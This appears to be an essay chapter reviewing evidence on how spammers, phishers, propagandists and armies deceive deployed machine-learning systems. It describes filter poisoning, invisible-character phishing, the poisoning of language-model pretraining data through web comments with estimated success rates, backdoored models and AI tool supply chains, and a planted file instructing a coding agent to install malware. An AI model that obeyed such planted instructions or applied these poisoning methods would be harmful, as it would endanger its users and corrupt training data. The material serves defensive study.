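WAPP gives each rule a confidence score based on how much evidence supports it and how varied the sources of that evidence are. The rule that rejected 28 of the 43 usernames had a score of 0.77. In an earlier calibration test, no rule with a score of 0.59 or more blocked a legitimate entry, but the entries in that test contained a narrower range of characters than the usernames did.

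## Deception of deployed systems

Spammers, phishers, propagandists and armies have reasons to deceive machine-learning systems, and some have been trying for more than twenty years. Their methods overlap only partly with those that researchers study. The evidence is incomplete because companies and governments don't detect every attempt and publish only some of what they detect.

### Early attacks on spam filters

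In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, who popularised filters that score words, argued that spammers would struggle to beat them by adding innocent words. The most innocent words in someone's mail are friends' names and terms from work. These differ for every recipient, and a spammer has no way of knowing them. (The toy spam filter assumed that the spammer did know them.)

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed tests of adding words to spam to get it past filters, including his own attacks on POPFile, a filter that scores words. At a 2004 conference he reported that adding random words got only 0.04% of spam messages through. He then tried an attack with feedback, in which each message contained a remote image that showed whether it had arrived. This attack fails if remote images are turned off. He used the reports to train a second filter to identify which words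 helped. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a short list of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

Other researchers got mixed results. Wittel and Wu needed only 50 common English words to get a message past SpamBayes, but the same method failed against another filter. Critics also objected that the test messages lacked most of the header information that filters normally use. Lowd and Meek found that adding random words didn't help, but adding words more typical of wanted mail did. Retraining the filter stopped all of their attacks, even when some of the new training data was poisoned.

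Graham-Cumming also tried flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one made-up word. The filter trained itself on everything it received, so each new word slightly lowered the spam probability of all the others. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each one delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

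All of these attackers were researchers. When Nelson and colleagues published their poisoning attack on SpamBayes in 2008, Justin Mason wrote on the filter's mailing list that it closely resembled one from a 2004 technical report, and that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since (Mason 2008, *interesting paper*). This is one expert's impression, but it is plausible because the attack makes a filter reject wanted mail, which does a spammer little good.

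### What large mail providers report

Spammers eventually turned to poisoning. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that Google saw at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammer groups marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", the kind of false labelling Kegelmeyer had warned about. Bursztein doesn't say how much damage the attempts did.

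Gmail was probably a better target for this than SpamBayes because it learns from many users at once. A spammer can open Gmail accounts and send false reports from them, but can't mislabel mail in a stranger's private filter. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and testing it on a fixed set of trusted examples. The limit on each user protects less when extra accounts are cheaper. According to Bursztein, such limits are a major reason for the black market in accounts and network addresses.

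Spammers routinely try to evade filters. One noticed that when an email repeated the same part, Gmail displayed only the last copy, so the spammer filled an invisible earlier part with the names of reputable websites. Google (2023) lists lookalike letters, invisible characters and added keywords among the usual methods. A new way of encoding text, designed to cope with such tricks, raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%. These are relative improvements over the previous system, so they don't show how much spam still gets through.

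Invisible characters returned in a large phishing campaign in 2026. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how attackers adopted a trick that had become popular for hiding instructions to AI models. They put invisible characters inside words such as "funding", so that a filter looking for the word misses it but a reader sees nothing odd. Loupia (2026), in *Les hackers utilisent une technique inventée pour piéger les IA*, reports that the campaign lasted several months and targeted people seeking loans in the United States.

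BugsToday's *Phishers Are Hiding Inside Text You Can't See* (2026) cites Microsoft's figure of 2.37 million messages on the campaign's busiest day. Microsoft also reported that other layers of defence, including sender reputation, link analysis and machine learning, caught more than 99% of observed messages. If that rate held on the busiest day, fewer than 23,700 messages got through. The true number could be higher, because the count excludes messages that Microsoft never recognised as part of the campaign.

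### Phishing pages and the missing gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, for cases of criminals using gradients. They found none, although most laboratory attacks on images use gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training set. In a small number of the others, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades, such as stretching a logo or restyling a company's name. They attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have foreseen.

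The way the researchers got their sample may have hidden the attacks they were looking for. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a detector of this kind works. It measures how closely a page resembles the pages of known brands, and what happens next depends on the score:

- If the score is high, the detector blocks the page as an imitation.
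- If it is in the middle, the page joins a queue for human analysts.
- If it is low, the detector treats the page as harmless.

The 9,000 pages went to human experts for checking because their scores fell in the middle. A skilled attacker would aim for a low score, and a page that got one would never join the queue. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove real attackers don't compute gradients.

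A larger study avoids part of this problem. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,514 phishing pages imitating 270 brands. The pages were reported to an industry clearing house between July 2021 and July 2023, so their inclusion didn't depend on one detector's uncertainty, though pages that nobody reported would still be missing. The seven detectors tested performed 20.7% worse on these pages than on the curated data sets in earlier papers. One detector caught 78% of phishing pages, but only because it flagged almost everything, including 93% of legitimate pages.

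Ji and colleagues also examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers had removed the login form that a detector looked for, others had produced logos or pages that the detector matched to something harmless, and many had just recoloured or removed a logo. In the laboratory, small calculated changes to logos also fooled several detectors, and changes designed for one detector could fool others. These detectors are therefore vulnerable to the attacks that researchers study, but phishers can often evade them with simpler methods.

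A phishing page also has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others as phishing. This matters for the choice of threat model because laboratory attackers are usually limited to small perturbations, whereas a phisher can redesign the whole page as long as enough visitors still trust it.

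### Searching without gradients

Real attackers adapt to defences, whether or not they compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and repeat, which is the same sort of search as a gradient attack but less efficient. Bursztein describes black-market services that help attackers adapt. Some test malicious files against every antivirus program, and others disguise files until no program detects them, sometimes with a warranty.

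More recent work has added little direct evidence on whether real attackers use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that watch networks for intruders, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of any known case. It argues that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or query it freely, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers.

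Cost probably explains much of the difference between how criminals and researchers attack. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of attack algorithms. The third-placed team's method might be better for a criminal whose page may soon be blocked. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

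A deployed model is also rarely the only defence. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, and the early ones were meant to stop attacks at scale, including probing with many queries. Few events reached the layer where deep learning was most useful, and attackers got no immediate answer. This makes it harder for an attacker to find one mistake and repeat it, as the attacker does in Goodfellow's example.

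Surveys suggest that practitioners see the same gap between research and practice. A 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues of 139 people who worked with machine learning was originally titled "Why do so?", after a reply to a question about whether they secured their models. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about the six most studied kinds of attack. All six applied to some real systems, but research often assumed that attackers had information that they seldom have in practice. Neither survey used a random sample of the industry, and respondents could only report attacks they had noticed.

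### From a comment box to a training set

Language models learn from web text that almost anyone can add to, so an attacker can poison their training data without access to the developer. Some large image collections are also vulnerable because they list web addresses instead of storing the images. Anyone who buys a listed domain whose registration has lapsed can replace its images. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of either of two popular collections this way. They also showed that an attacker could time Wikipedia edits to appear in a published copy of the site before editors could remove them.

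Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern open collection of training text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf and colleagues, asks whether an attacker could use ordinary websites instead, by posting comments automatically. It introduces a measure called HALFLIFE, the probability that an attempted insertion ends up in the finished training data:

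P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text is captured) × P(page is not filtered out)

Each probability assumes that the previous stage succeeded. The researchers estimated the probabilities from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. They inserted their comments into stored copies of the pages to avoid harming real sites.

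| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the last three rows gives 5.5%, and multiplying all five gives 0.13%. At the 0.13% rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, which is feasible with automated software.

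An attacker could do much better by looking for English pages that have comments, because the rates in the first and fourth rows mostly reflect choosing pages at random. If the other rates stayed the same, each attempt would have about a 10% chance of success, and 250 successes would take about 2,600 comments. But the estimate may also be too high, because some comment systems restrict who can post. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Some sites would also delete the comments as spam.

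The figure of 250 comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues and may not apply here. Their poisoned documents were more than thirty times as long as the inserted comments, which averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. Their backdoor also produced gibberish, which is easier to remove than a plain claim. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, a trigger phrase in 6.7%, and a plain claim that one company is better than another in 65.3%.

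Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and conclude that comments could affect more documents. But the 0.13% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so it is a share of the crawl only if the attacker tries every page in it.

Advertisements proved unusable, although they let outsiders place text on many sites at once. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because browsers load the content separately after the page itself. Even when the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in full, none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

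They also tested how such comments affect a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Then they measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the favoured company's name in new comparisons.

| Share of training tokens poisoned | 1.3-billion-parameter model after pretraining | Same model after instruction training |
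|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Clean instruction training removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, by contrast, worked better in larger models and survived clean training. A preference between two companies may be easier to remove than a backdoor because ordinary text discusses the companies but doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger.

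The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, would take 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 8 million random pages to produce a shift of two percentage points in the finished model.

### Propaganda in chatbot answers

Some people think propagandists are already doing this. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. The network publishes millions of articles but attracts few human readers, and NewsGuard concluded that its real audience was AI systems.

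Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. In their own test of popular chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. They argued that the chatbots found the propaganda because reliable sources had published little on the topics they searched for.

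The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the difference between the two rates. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that it knew the network had spread, and worded some questions about them as a malicious user might. Its result therefore shows that the network's claims can reach users, but neither rate estimates how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If the network changed the models through their training data, chatbots should repeat its claims even with web search turned off, and new reliable articles should make little difference until developers retrain the models. If the cause is a gap in search results, the claims should mostly disappear when search is turned off or when reliable articles fill the gap. Graf and colleagues measured a small effect after instruction training, which gives some support to the search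 explanation, though the commercial chatbots are far larger than the models they tested. The cause determines whether developers should clean the training data or the search results.

### Poisoned models and tampered software

Researchers have shown several times that attackers could plant backdoors in AI agents before anyone installs them. Hu and colleagues showed this with pretraining text, and ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes planting backdoors in the data and models that developers take from others. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), explains how poisoned data sets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run malicious code. These studies describe what an attacker can do and do not count attacks on real users.

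In the same autumn, attackers used tampered software against users of AI tools. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October, Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions offered an altered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours. The altered copy created a hidden way to log in to the victim's computer, which Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that in November, two releases of Microsoft's framework for building agents stole passwords and access tokens.

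The attackers in these two cases altered program code, not training data, and did not have to deceive a model, although the headlines use the words "backdoored" and "poisoned". Someone who can put malicious code directly on a developer's computer has little reason to poison a data set and wait months for a company to train on it.

In a case from October, the security company Forever Security found a text file in a Downloads folder with instructions meant to deceive Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, into installing a malicious package. The attack targeted the model while it was in use and required no influence over its training.

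The lack of known backdoor attacks through training data is only weak evidence that there are none. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. If only one planted backdoor in ten would have been discovered by now, hearing of none would lower the odds that a particular model contains one by only 10%. The better reason to think such attacks are rare is that attackers have had easier options.

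### Hiding from military sensors

Armies trying to deceive each other now also have to consider models that search images and signals. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined a US force looking for one valuable enemy asset. The force uses a model to combine data from cameras, radar and intercepted signals. People check the detections the model reports, but there is too much data for them to check the rest.

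The researchers first ran a small experiment to test how much an attacker has to know. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and attacked it several times, varying how much information the attacker had. The classifier labeled 73% of unaltered images correctly.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
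| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. One reason they gave was that such attacks require a lot of knowledge. Their own experiment gives this little support, because an attacker with no information about the model did almost as much damage as one with full information. But the attacker with no information still had to collect suitable data and train a substitute model.

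Their argument about how an attack would be delivered is stronger. In the experiment, the attacker changed the pixels directly. In the field, that would mean breaking into the other side's network, and anyone who managed that could do more destructive things there. Otherwise the attacker has to change the object itself with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces, and the changes have to work against every type of sensor. Ordinary camouflage is often cheaper and more effective.

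The study left out decoys, partly because its sponsor preferred to focus on hiding. This limits its conclusion, because using several sensors doesn't help equally against both. Suppose a system raises an alarm whenever any of its three sensors detects the asset, and a trick has an independent 50% chance of fooling each sensor. Hiding works 12.5% of the time, because it has to fool all three sensors, while a decoy works 87.5% of the time, because it has to fool only one. Requiring all three sensors to agree would reverse the two figures. Defenders therefore have to decide whether missing a real asset or responding to a decoy would do more harm.

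In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. It funded work on theory, defences against broad classes of attack instead of single ones, and more realistic tests. DARPA followed it in 2025 with SABER, which aims to build a team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. The move towards field tests suggests that laboratory results had not settled how much such attacks matter.

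### Fooling a sensor, a model or a commander

Evidence from the war in Ukraine mostly concerns decoys and altered appearance. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers. Russian drones spotted the decoys and passed on their positions, and within a few weeks Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. People could make this mistake as easily as a model, because the drone's picture didn't contain enough detail to distinguish wood from metal.

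Russian crews later covered parked bombers with car tyres. Observers first guessed that the tyres were protection against drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited them as an example of confusing computer vision, since many models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. A person would still see a bomber in the same picture. This is about as close as public evidence comes to an adversarial example in war, but it isn't known how many weapons missed because of the tyres.

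The two cases need different remedies. A third kind of deception, in which the sensors and models work properly but someone draws the wrong conclusion, needs another.

| Who or what is fooled | How | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor | The decoy and the real object produce the same data | A different type of sensor, such as one that measures heat |
| A model | The data show the difference, but the model misses it | Retraining, or a person who looks at the picture |
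| A commander | The report is accurate but suggests a false plan, as when real tanks gather where no attack will come | Other intelligence about the enemy's intentions |

Only the middle row describes a failure of machine learning in the narrow sense. A perfectly robust classifier would still report a convincing wooden launcher as a launcher, and would correctly report the tanks. One deception can also fall under more than one row. The wooden launchers fooled the drone's camera, but they were worth building because a commander then fired missiles at them.

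Once defenders notice a trick, they can often respond quickly. A software update can reach a model within hours, but retraining staff takes weeks. Zhang and colleagues compare the situation to radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways around the other's equipment and the faster one gained the advantage. Noticing the deception is the least predictable step, because it depends on luck and on how often someone checks. In their scenario, people review only what the model detects. These reviewers would soon notice a flood of decoys, but might never learn about an asset the model missed.

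### Attacks that nobody counts

Defenders notice failed attacks more often than successful ones, which affects nearly all the evidence from deployed systems. Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts against a system and 5% succeed. The defender notices 99% of the failures, because the system blocked them, but only 10% of the successes. The records then contain 9,405 failures and 50 successes, which gives an apparent success rate of about 0.5% instead of 5%. Better attacks make the error worse if they are also harder to notice.

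Organisations also choose what to publish. A mail provider is more likely to announce that it stopped a campaign than that it missed one, and a security company benefits from describing threats that its products address. Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that firms selling statistical filters said poisoning didn't work, while firms selling other kinds said it did. In war, both sides have reasons to exaggerate their successes and hide what fooled them. Even if a report of ten missiles wasted on decoys is honest, readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many decoys attracted none.

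In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows about every attempt and every success, so experiments are a better guide than field evidence to how often a given attack works. But the researcher has also chosen the attacker's aims and methods, so field evidence better shows which attacks people bother to make.

Attackers of deployed systems adapt to defences, as the tests of published defences assumed, and they prefer to vary tricks that already work, as the later opponents of KataGo did. The false reports to Gmail confirm that people will corrupt training labels when they can do so with little effort. Phishing detectors performed worse on newly collected pages than on curated ones, just as image classifiers performed worse on rebuilt test sets.

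Tests and reports from deployed systems differ most on the form and success rate of attacks. Real attackers seldom limit themselves to small changes in the input, because they only need to fool a hurried reader or a distant camera. Tests of a single defence often end with the attacker succeeding more than 90% of the time, whereas Microsoft reported stopping more than 99% of the messages it observed in the 2026 phishing campaign. The gap is partly real, because the messages had to pass several defences and the senders had designed their trick for only one of them. It may also come partly from messages that nobody noticed, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.
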